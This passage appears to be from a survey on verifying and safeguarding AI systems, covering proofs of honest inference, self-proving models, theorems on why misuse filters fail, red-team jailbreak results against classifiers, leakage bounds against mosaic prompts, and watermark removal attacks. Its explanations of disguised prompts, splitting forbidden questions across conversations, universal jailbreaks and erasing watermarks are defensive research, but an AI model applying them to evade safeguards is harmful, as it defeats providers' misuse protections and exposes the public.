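2. The hospital picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives 38. The contractor sends f(5, y) = 16y + 11, and the hospital checks that 11 and 27 add up to 38.
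3. The hospital picks a random y, say 2, where this formula gives 43. It computes f(5, 2) itself, also gets 43, and accepts.

A contractor that claimed 14 would have to send a false formula for x in step 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula gives a wrong value for at least 100 of the 101 possible choices of x. The contractor would then have to defend another false claim in the next round. Real systems use primes with dozens of digits, so a false claim has almost no chance of going undetected. Each round removes one variable, so a sum of a trillion terms takes 40 rounds. The random challenges replace the rival who points out false claims in refereed learning.

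The contractor can avoid a back-and-forth exchange with every customer by computing each challenge from a cryptographic hash of the messages so far. This method, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, is easy to get wrong. *VRMaaS* explains that the hash must cover the whole public statement, every commitment and all earlier messages. If it leaves out a public input, for example, a cheating contractor can choose that input after seeing the challenge.

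These proofs prevent a contractor from secretly substituting a cheaper model, changing its answers based on earlier queries, or misreporting the probabilities that consensus sampling needs. But if the committed model has a backdoor, its answer to an altered scan will still come with a valid proof.

### Cost, trusted hardware and spot checks

Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the computation itself, and training is a much larger computation than answering a query. Training a language model on 20 billion tokens takes roughly 60 billion times as much arithmetic as using it to process one token. Vafa and colleagues include proofs of honest training among the ways to prevent backdoors, but say that making them efficient for models of today's size still needs practical work.

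Trusted hardware is much faster. A chip with a protected area runs the model and signs a statement of which program it ran. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan give two examples, Intel's SGX from 2015 and Nvidia's H100 graphics processor from 2023, which cloud providers offer for confidential computing. The hospital then relies on the manufacturer instead of a hardness assumption. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can sign false statements about any model.

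The hospital could also repeat a random part of the work. Suppose the contractor saves the state of the model at regular points that divide the training into 1,000 stretches, and the hospital reruns 20 of them. If the contractor cheated in 100 stretches, the hospital has about an 88 per cent chance of catching it. If the contractor cheated in only one, the chance is 2 per cent. Different processors also round numbers slightly differently, so the hospital has to accept small deviations, and the contractor could use these to steer the training.

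Spot checks work better against a contractor that cheats all the time than against one that cheats rarely. If the hospital reruns 1 per cent of answers, it will soon notice if the contractor is using a cheaper model for everybody, but it will miss an altered answer for one patient 99 times out of 100. Only a proof or trusted hardware would help that patient.

### Honest randomness and false records

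A proof of training must also cover the random numbers, as the networks of cosines show. Vafa and colleagues have an honest party provide them. The hospital could send a random seed after the contractor has committed to the data, since a contractor that knew the seed earlier could choose data to suit it. The proof would then show that every random number came from that seed.

A hospital with private records can instead use secure two-party computation to train the model jointly with the contractor. The contractor cannot depart from the procedure or learn anything about the hospital's records.

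Neither method can rule out poisoned data. Vafa and colleagues explain that cryptography typically limits a real attacker to what an idealised one could do, and the idealised attacker follows the rules but still chooses its own inputs. Training records are inputs, so a proof that the contractor trained on exactly these 100,000 records is still valid if 2,000 of them have false labels.

Goldwasser and colleagues add that a model can be poor even when the data is good and the training is run correctly, for instance because the training got stuck. PAC verification would reveal this, since it tests the model itself, however the contractor produced it. But it only bounds the average error, so the model could still have a backdoor.

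### Answers that come with a proof

A patient cares most about whether one particular answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to prove to a verifier that each answer is correct. The verifier is a fixed program that people write for one kind of task and prove to be sound, meaning that it is unlikely to accept a wrong answer. It may query the model several times before accepting or rejecting an answer. Soundness holds for every input and every model, including a malicious model with access to the verifier's code and unlimited computing power. The guarantee for the model itself is only an average over inputs. A model is *β-self-proving* if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β on an input drawn from a given distribution.

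The test task was to find the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 1,071 and 462 it is 21. The model proves this by supplying the numbers −3 and 7, because −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. The verifier checks this equation and that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 21, so no common divisor is larger than 21. If the model answered 7, no proof could succeed, because adding whole-number multiples of 1,071 and 462 always gives a multiple of 21.

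There are two ways to train such a model. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates a collection of answers and proofs that the verifier has accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This needs no examples, but it works only if the model already succeeds some of the time. Amit and colleagues trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

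| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The intermediate steps come from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to compute the proof. The model also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps than its training examples included, so it did more than copy the algorithm. Learning from verifier feedback took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning.

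The model trained on plain transcripts gave a correct answer without a valid proof for more than a third of the pairs. A user who insists on proof would lose those answers but would never accept a wrong one. Amit and colleagues also proved that transcript learning produces a self-proving model under conditions that include concavity, which neural networks do not generally satisfy. The number of examples in the theorem grows with the square of the proof length.

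*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training with automatic checks as now the dominant method for the later stages of language-model training. This training does not always produce self-proving models. For multiple-choice medical questions, for example, the check can compare the model's choice with an answer key. A new patient has no answer key, so the model may be more accurate after training but still cannot prove its answer.

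Mathematics and software are better suited to self-proving models. The proof assistant Lean is a fixed verifier that can check proofs of any statement written in its language. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) lists several earlier systems that learned to write proofs for Lean and similar programs. For software, tools such as Dafny check whether code meets a written specification, though the specification may be wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) argues that such checks are among the few safeguards that can keep up with the amount of code AI now writes.

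Every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier, but the honest prover may need an infeasible amount of computing power.

### When nobody can write the verifier

No such program exists for the hospital's classifier, because there is no known rule for telling from a scan whether a patient has a tumour, as there is for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A model could prove that it calculated a dose correctly from the patient's weight, but not that the patient needs the drug.

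One substitute is a verifier learned from examples. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies such verifiers for step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language. For most problems from a given distribution, the learned verifier accepts no false reasoning, whatever its source, though it may reject some correct reasoning. The guarantee does not cover problems that an attacker chooses.

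Developers can also train the prover and the verifier against each other, as in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). Paradise reports that the order of play matters in the simplest version of this game, where the prover sends a single message. If the verifier fixes its strategy first, every equilibrium gives a complete and sound proof system, because the verifier must handle any prover. If the prover moves first, the verifier only has to handle that one prover, and soundness can fail.

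A doctor could question the model and decide whether to believe it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly, which people don't do. Repeating the checks also helps less when the verifier is human. If each check catches a false claim half the time and the checks are independent, the claim passes all twenty less than once in a million attempts. But a doctor who overlooks a flaw once may well overlook it all twenty times.

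## Users who misuse a model: what filters cannot do and what can be bounded

Proving that an answer is correct does not help when the correct answer is itself dangerous. A poisoner who asks the hospital's chatbot about lethal doses benefits from a more reliable model. The hospital has invited its users to ask questions, so it can only decide which ones to answer.

### Why misuse is hard to define

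Whether a chatbot's answer does harm depends on who receives it and for what purpose, whereas a classifier's answer is right or wrong regardless of the recipient. A poisoner and a nurse who suspects an accidental overdose may type the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two medical examples of this overlap. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and the developers of the blood pressure drug captopril began by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In computer security, Anthropic separates legitimate from harmful work by asking who is doing it and under what authorisation. A question often doesn't include this information, and a malicious user can lie about it.

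A user can also combine harmless answers to do harm. It is reasonable to explain how hospital bills are worded, or which charges confuse older patients, but the two answers together would help a fraudster. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls such combinations mosaic prompts and points out that a user can ask for each piece in a separate conversation.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* succeeds by making the model produce a forbidden text, as in a jailbreak. An *inferential adversary* succeeds by learning the answer to a forbidden question, even if every reply is acceptable on its own. In the paper's experiments, a small model asked a series of harmless-looking questions of a larger one whose inputs and outputs were filtered. This yielded 1.5 to 2.4 times as much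 forbidden information as a standard jailbreaking method and set off the filters less often. The difference in information gained was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

### Filters that run faster than the model

Even if everyone agreed which requests are harmful, a fast filter could not always recognise them. The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996. They are quick to make but take a chosen number of sequential steps to solve, so extra processors do not help.

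In a toy version of the puzzle, the solver starts with 2, squares it ten times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can use this to take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maker can replace this exponent with its remainder on division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With a product of two very large primes and a billion squarings, the maker still needs only a moment, but everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do the squarings one after another.

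Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used such puzzles to prove a limit on input filters. Their theorem assumes that repeated squaring really cannot be sped up. There is then a constant c below 1 for which the following holds. Take any running time t within a broad range, any language model that needs about t steps per token, and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. There exist a second model, not much slower than the first, and a fast procedure for writing harmful prompts, such that:

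- For every request on a list of harmful ones, the procedure writes a prompt that makes the second model respond almost exactly as the first would respond to the open request.
- On innocent prompts, the two models almost always behave identically.
- No filter that takes far fewer than tᶜ steps can tell the procedure's prompts from innocent ones with more than a small advantage.

The filter fails because it has too little computing time to work out the real request in these prompts, while the model has enough. A filter this fast must either let nearly all of these prompts through or reject harmless ones about as often as it rejects these.

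The theorem shows only that some model has this weakness, not that the hospital's chatbot does. Ball and colleagues concede that their model behaves in a contrived way, but argue that an outsider who builds a filter without seeing a model's internals needs one that works for every model. They also point out that in 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum through a flaw that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that researchers have since exploited a similar gap in several widely used chatbots.

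The same article states that any safety system with less computing power than the model will always have vulnerabilities, which is a stronger claim than the theorem. If c were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million steps, so it would not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power.

Unlike the backdoors in the hospital's classifier, this weakness needs no secret key, so any user could exploit it. If the model's developer shares a key with a malicious user, Ball and colleagues prove a stronger result from the weaker assumption that one-way functions exist. Every feasible input filter then fails, even one with more computing power than the model. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them face a similar limit if there are watermarks their edits cannot remove.

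### Filters that read the answer

An output filter sees both the question and the answer, but Ball and colleagues prove that this is not always enough to detect harm, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For any model whose answers vary enough, and any measure of harm, they construct a second model and a second measure. The two measures almost always agree about the first model's ordinary answers. The second model's answers are harmful by the second measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's.

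This works because the new measure takes far more computation than the filter can perform. It represents an answer's consequences in the world, which may become clear only much later. For example, a chatbot could write a plausible cost-cutting plan that turns out to exclude certain patients. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem does not cover a recipe that any chemist would identify as dangerous.

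In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues reached a broader conclusion from a stricter requirement. They required a filter to block every text that some reader could decode into a forbidden one, even when the readers' codes are unknown. Any text could be a coded version of any other, so the filter must block everything or nothing. This result assumes that the model can apply whatever code the user chooses.

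Some limits hold even for filters with unlimited time. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any finite text. A filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would ever delete a patient's record, because no algorithm can predict what every program will eventually do. Any filter that blocks every program that would delete a record must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

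Real chatbots limit the length of their answers. For any fixed limit, a perfect filter exists in principle, but there is no general method for finding it. The ban on deleting records is easy to enforce while a program runs, because a monitor that sees each action and can stop it only has to recognise the command to delete. The defences for agents rely on the same fact.

### Defences that the theorems leave open

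The theorem about input filters does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. In the conference version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. They had earlier objected that anyone with such a powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. The objection is weaker if the model's only fault is that it complies too readily with requests. A second copy could then work out what the user is really asking for in each prompt, which would roughly double the computation.

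Another option, which takes less computation, is to look inside the model. A model has to uncover a disguised request before it can act on it, so the numbers it computes along the way should contain traces of the request. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) criticises external filters for ignoring this information. A *probe* is a simple formula, trained on examples, that turns these internal numbers into a harmfulness score. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

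The theorem does not apply to a probe, even one that uses this little compute, because the model has already done the heavy computation. But nobody has proved that a probe will find the traces, and a malicious developer could hide them by obfuscating the network.

Refusing unusual inputs would stop many crude attacks, but not the prompts in the theorem, which look like ordinary ones. The theorem applies only if ordinary prompts vary a great deal. It therefore does not cover a chatbot that accepts only a few hundred approved questions, though such a chatbot would be much less useful.

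A filter that stops most misuse can still be worth having. Amer and colleagues note that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error, but that a low average error does not limit the damage from users who search for mistakes. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and one attack in 1,000 succeeds. A service with a billion uses a day would then have 100 successful attacks a day, even if its filter made no mistakes with other users.

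### How well deployed classifiers work

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, on its *constitutional classifiers*, which learn from artificial examples based on a written set of rules. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They paid testers to look for a single method that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a bypass as serious if it worked for more than five questions and the answers had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's.

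| System | Computing cost relative to the first | Serious bypasses found | Bypasses per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
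| A probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the last system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to the classifier. The whole system refuses one query in 2,000. Anthropic's first published version, from 2025, refused queries almost eight times as often and added 23 per cent to computing costs. During an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a method that worked for all eight questions.

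The cost clearly fell, but the gain in security is less certain. With only one bypass in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28 per million, which is higher than the first system's. An attacker needs only one success, which took 30 hours here, and can then reuse the method. Experts outside the paid programme found methods that worked against the third system for all kinds of forbidden questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces such universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

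Evading a classifier can make the model's answers worse, though. Two evasion methods lowered a model's score on a difficult science test from 74 per cent, one to 49 per cent and the other to 32 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce the quality of answers less.

Other tests show that attacks now take longer but still succeed. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported in December 2025 that the institute could bypass every system it had tested. The time it needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

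How well a model resists jailbreaks also depends on the type of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributes improvements in resistance to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models.

Developers can make a filter stricter, but it will then block more harmless questions. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in 2026, the filter sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them. An update in August reduced these transfers by about 85 per cent, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. This limits what a user can gain without evading the filter. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of Fable 5, the model performs about as well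 on hacking tasks as the weaker model.

Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of a draft scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. Like all test results, these findings do not prove a limit on what an attacker could do.

### Limiting what a set of answers can teach

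A bound on misuse requires a measure of what the user learns. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) compare the probability p₀ that an attacker gives to the correct answer to a forbidden question before using the model with the probability p₁ afterwards. They define the leakage as p₁ × log₂(p₁/p₀) bits. If the attacker's confidence rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the leakage is about 2.9 bits. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only 0.03 bits, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

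A defence meets the definition for k questions and a budget of ε bits if its expected leakage is at most ε for any k questions the attacker asks and any prior knowledge within an agreed range. Gaining confidence in a wrong answer does not count as leakage. Glukhov and colleagues compare the idea to differential privacy, which researchers developed after finding that people can combine other details in a dataset to identify individuals even when the names are deleted.

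One simple defence meets the definition by giving the model's real answer with probability q and an empty reply otherwise. To keep the leakage from one question within a budget, q must be the budget divided by the most that any single answer could leak. Under suitable independence assumptions, k questions leak at most k times the budget for one. Without those assumptions, the bound has an extra term for what the answers reveal in combination.

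Suppose a forbidden question has four possible answers and every attacker starts with a blind guess. Learning the correct answer leaks 1 × log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. If the hospital allows 0.5 bits over ten questions, each question may leak 0.05 bits, so q is 0.05/2, or 2.5 per cent. An attacker who asks for the answer ten times has a 22 per cent chance of getting it, and the expected leakage is 0.45 bits.

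Wherever the hospital applies this defence, honest users also receive a real answer only once in 40 attempts, so the chatbot loses 97.5 per cent of its usefulness. The hospital could apply the defence only to risky subjects, but it would then have to recognise every question that might help an attacker, including those that look harmless.

More sophisticated defences cannot avoid the conflict entirely. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under any defence that meets the definition, an honest user can learn much only if what they want to know differs from the forbidden answer, or if the reply makes attackers more confident in harmless conclusions. If a nurse and a poisoner need the same fact and start with the same knowledge, the nurse can expect to learn no more of it than the poisoner does.

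The guarantee also weakens if the hospital cannot tell which questions come from the same person. Someone with 20 unlinked accounts can ask 200 questions instead of ten. The bound then rises to 10 bits, which is no limit at all because the whole answer contains only 2, and the chance of getting the answer rises to more than 99 per cent. To keep the ten-question bound over 200 questions, the chatbot could give a real answer only once in 800 attempts. The same problem arises if several people share their answers, or if one person uses chatbots from several companies.

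Checking identities would help link accounts and could supply some of the context that the text of a question lacks. Anthropic already offers verified life scientists access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. However, nobody can compute the bound for a realistic chatbot, because that would require a list of forbidden questions and their answers, a description of everything attackers might already know, and the worst possible leakage over all questions.

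### Models that users can retrain

Filters, probes and leakage budgets work only while the provider runs the model. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, so users can run it on their own computers without these safeguards. They can also fine-tune it to answer questions it used to refuse. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI considers open-weight models particularly hard to protect against misuse and has seen less progress with them.

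A developer can leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data so the model never learns it. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. A user who has the missing material can train the model on it.

Neither the filter theorems nor the leakage bounds provide a proven barrier to retraining. The closest result in the work on backdoors converts a network into one whose gradient is zero, so gradient descent cannot change it. But the proof covers only gradient descent on the network as delivered. A user who has the weights can edit them before running gradient descent, or train another network to imitate the model's answers.

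No barrier could completely prevent misuse, because a user with enough data and computing power can train a new model from scratch. At best, we could prove that misusing the published model takes almost as much data and computing power as training a new one.

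## Watermarks that trace a model's output

A provider that can't prevent every misuse of its model can try to make the output traceable. It can add a *watermark*, a hidden statistical signal, while the model generates text or images, and a detection program can find the signal later. Suppose somebody uses the hospital's chatbot to write hundreds of letters urging patients to stop taking a medicine. If the letters contain the signal, the hospital knows that its chatbot was probably involved.

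### What a watermark should guarantee

Researchers want a watermark to have four properties. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, defined the first two in cryptographic terms:

- *Undetectability*: without the secret key, marked output is computationally indistinguishable from the original model's output, even for a user who sends many prompts of their choice. The mark therefore cannot lower the quality in any way that a feasible test could measure.
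- *A low false-alarm rate*: the detector almost never flags a text whose author had no access to the key or to marked output. The key is random, so this holds for every such text, however unusual its style. Programs that look for typical AI phrasing offer no such guarantee, and they falsely accuse non-native English writers more often than others.
- *Robustness*: the detector still recognises a text after edits of a stated kind and amount.
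- *Unforgeability*: nobody else can produce a text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model.

A provider that publishes the detection key gives up undetectability, because anyone who can run the detector can tell marked text from unmarked text. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) hides a digital signature in the text that anyone with the public key can detect. The output therefore looks unmarked only to people without that key.

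Robustness conflicts with unforgeability. A mark that survives small edits also survives if someone inserts "not" into "take this with food", which makes the hospital appear to have given the opposite advice. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) offers two detectors for the same text. One needs the secret key and tolerates edits. The other is public and identifies which parts the model wrote, and nobody can feasibly forge text that passes it. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) adds a procedure that recovers the original output from an edited text, which would expose the inserted "not".

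### Steering the random choices

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, then uses a random number to pick one. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) select a random set of "green" tokens before each word and make the model somewhat more likely to use them. Their detector checks whether a text contains more green tokens than expected by chance. The watermark changes the model's probabilities, so a user could in principle notice it.

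Christ, Gunn and Zamir keep the model's probabilities and replace only the random numbers used to sample from them. They treat text as a string of bits, with about 17 bits for each of GPT-4's 100,277 possible tokens. For each bit, the key supplies a number u between 0 and 1. If the model gives the value 1 a probability of p, the output is 1 when u is at most p, and 0 otherwise. Since u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the output is 1 with probability exactly p, as it would be without the watermark.

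The detector knows the secret numbers but not the probabilities, because it does not have the prompt. It gives each 1 a score of ln(1/u) and each 0 a score of ln(1/(1 − u)), so the score is high when a 1 coincides with a small u or a 0 with a large one. Here is an example with four bits:

| Model's probability of a 1 | Secret number u | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.61 |
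| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0 | 1.20 |

The total is 5.63. Text unrelated to the key scores 1 per bit on average, or 4 in total. For example, the bits 0011 would score about 3.4 against the same secret numbers.

Four bits are too few to identify marked text, because the scores of unmarked text also vary by chance. The scores of L unmarked bits add up to about L, with a standard deviation of √L. The mark raises the expected total by 0.69 times the *entropy*, which measures in bits how random the model's choices were. A choice with even odds adds 0.69 to the expected score, one with odds of 90 to 10 adds 0.33, and one with only one possible outcome adds nothing.

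A text of 10,000 bits is about 590 tokens long. Suppose the detector raises an alarm if the total exceeds 10,600, which is six standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. This happens by chance about twice in a billion comparisons. For the watermark to add 600 points on average, the text needs about 870 bits of entropy, or 1.5 bits per token. A text four times as long needs only twice as much total entropy, so the mark is easier to find in long texts.

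Every undetectable watermark needs entropy in the model's responses. If a question has only one possible answer, any change would be noticeable. More generally, Christ and colleagues prove that if a scheme marks responses that have only t bits of entropy, a user can detect the mark with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. Detection is easy for 10 bits and infeasible for 200.

The guarantee depends on the *empirical entropy* of the particular response, which is log₂(1/q) if the model had probability q of producing it. High average entropy is not enough, because a model could give the same short reply 99 per cent of the time and a very long random string otherwise. Its average entropy would be high, but 99 per cent of its replies would be too predictable to carry a watermark.

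So far, the scheme works for only one response. If the hospital used the same secret numbers again, the chatbot would give the same answer every time a patient repeated a question. Christ and colleagues solve this as follows:

1. Generate the beginning of the response with ordinary randomness, until it contains enough empirical entropy, say 128 bits.
2. Feed this beginning, the position of the next bit and the secret key into a pseudorandom function, which returns the number u for that bit.
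3. To detect the mark, try every possible beginning of the text and compute the score of the rest.

Any two responses share a beginning with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If none do, anyone who could distinguish marked text from unmarked text could also distinguish the pseudorandom function from a truly random one, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist. Some such assumption is necessary because someone with unlimited computing power could try every key.

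Changing the beginning of the text alters all the numbers that depend on it. A second version of the scheme restarts regularly, so detection needs only a long enough intact excerpt. But edits scattered throughout a text may leave no such excerpt.

### Pseudorandom codes

Christ and Gunn made the mark survive scattered edits with a new kind of error-correcting code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair transmission errors, and this redundancy is usually easy to see. In a *pseudorandom code*, the encoded strings, or codewords, look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after some of the bits have changed.

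The provider marks a response by drawing a fresh codeword and using it in place of the model's random bits. When the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, it outputs the codeword's bit. When one value is more likely, the output must sometimes differ from the codeword to keep the model's probabilities unchanged. The detector treats these differences, like later edits, as transmission errors.

The secret key is a list of small groups of positions. In every codeword, the bits in each group add up to an even number before the encoder adds random errors. Without those errors, linear algebra would be enough to show that the codewords are not random.

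Suppose there are 10,000 groups of five positions, and errors of all kinds have flipped 20 per cent of the bits at random. A group then still has an even sum with probability (1 + 0.6⁵)/2, or 53.9 per cent, so about 5,390 groups are even. In an unrelated text, about 5,000 would be even, give or take 50. The groups must not be so small that an attacker could find them by trying all possible ones, or so large that errors make their sums almost as likely to be odd as even.

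The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard, which roughly means that nobody can feasibly solve a large system of yes-or-no equations if some of the answers are wrong. Christ and Gunn need either a strong version of this assumption or a weaker version plus a second assumption called planted XOR. After an anonymous reviewer pointed out that planted XOR was false for the parameters in an earlier version of their paper, they changed the parameters. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) reports that later work weakened the assumptions for codes with a secret key.

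Under these assumptions, the watermark survives cropping and random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half, provided that enough entropy remains. If the text also has few repeated words, the watermark survives random deletions at any fixed rate below 100 per cent. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that no cryptographic watermark on binary strings can survive changes to more than half of the encoded bits, so the limit for substitutions cannot be improved.

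These rates leave less room for edits than they seem to, because any bit where the model's output differs from the codeword already counts as an error. If the model gives one value of a bit a 90 per cent probability, its output differs from the codeword's bit 40 per cent of the time before anyone edits it. With groups of five, the detector would then need about 600 million groups to get as clear a signal as in the example, so the text would have to be roughly 600 million bits long. Smaller groups would reduce this number but make the key easier to find.

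Real edits are not random either. Golowich and Moitra (2024) constructed an undetectable watermark that survives insertions, substitutions and deletions that an adversary chooses, up to a constant fraction of the text. Their codes can only indicate whether a mark is present. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) develops codes that withstand edits and can carry a long message, such as the model's name and version.

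Pseudorandom codes suit images better than text, because a diffusion model starts from a large array of random noise. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2025) use a codeword to choose this noise. The detector estimates the noise from the finished image, and the code corrects errors in the estimate. In tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, the watermark preserved image quality and was robust.

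Open-weight models are harder to watermark because users can supply their own random numbers. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) therefore embeds the watermark in the weights so that it can be detected from the output alone. The proof that users cannot remove the watermark depends on assumptions about what they know.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that all undetectable and robust watermarks involve pseudorandom codes. If a model's normal output is a string of coin tosses, its marked output must also look like coin tosses and still be recognisable after edits, so the watermark is itself a pseudorandom code.

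### Whether a determined user can always remove the mark

A guarantee against a stated amount of editing does not cover a user who keeps editing. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no feasible attacker can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

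- The attacker can judge whether a changed answer is as good a response to the prompt as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a feasible number of such changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

After enough changes, the answer is almost independent of the text that the attacker started with, and therefore of the secret key. The low false-alarm rate, which protects innocent writers, then guarantees that the detector will almost certainly not flag the answer, so a strong watermark is impossible. The attacker does not need to know the key or the scheme, or to have a model as capable as the marked one. The final answer may differ in meaning from the original, but for a student who wants a good grade, a different essay of the same quality is just as useful.

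Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. A question with only one good answer violates the second assumption, but that answer can't carry a watermark either. Zhang and colleagues also attacked three text watermarks. The attacks reduced the average detection scores from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations to 0.7–1.6, and the original texts did only slightly better than the altered ones in comparisons made using GPT-4.

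Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the two assumptions on three text watermarks, including that of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *Sandcastles in the Storm*. To test the assumption about changes, they took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the result came from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts never became independent of their origin. To test the assumption about quality, they compared automatic judges with human ratings of 795 altered texts. The best judge achieved an F1 score, which reflects both false positives and false negatives, of 77.4 per cent.

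The attacks removed the mark in 26.1 per cent of cases on average. Volunteers reviewed a sample of the successes and found that about 60 per cent were worse than the original, which reduced the average success rate to 10.5 per cent.

These results show that the theorem's assumptions did not hold for the attacks tested, but they do not show that the watermarks are safe. An attacker only needs to remove the mark, not every trace of the original text. A quarter of the attacks removed the mark even though none of the texts had become independent of their starting point. The averages also cover seven attack methods, but a real attacker could choose the best one. After human review, the best method succeeded 18 per cent of the time against one watermark, 23 per cent against another and 49 per cent against the third. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that they had few reviewers and that better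 automatic judges could make the attacks more effective.

### Watermarks, attacks and defences for classifiers

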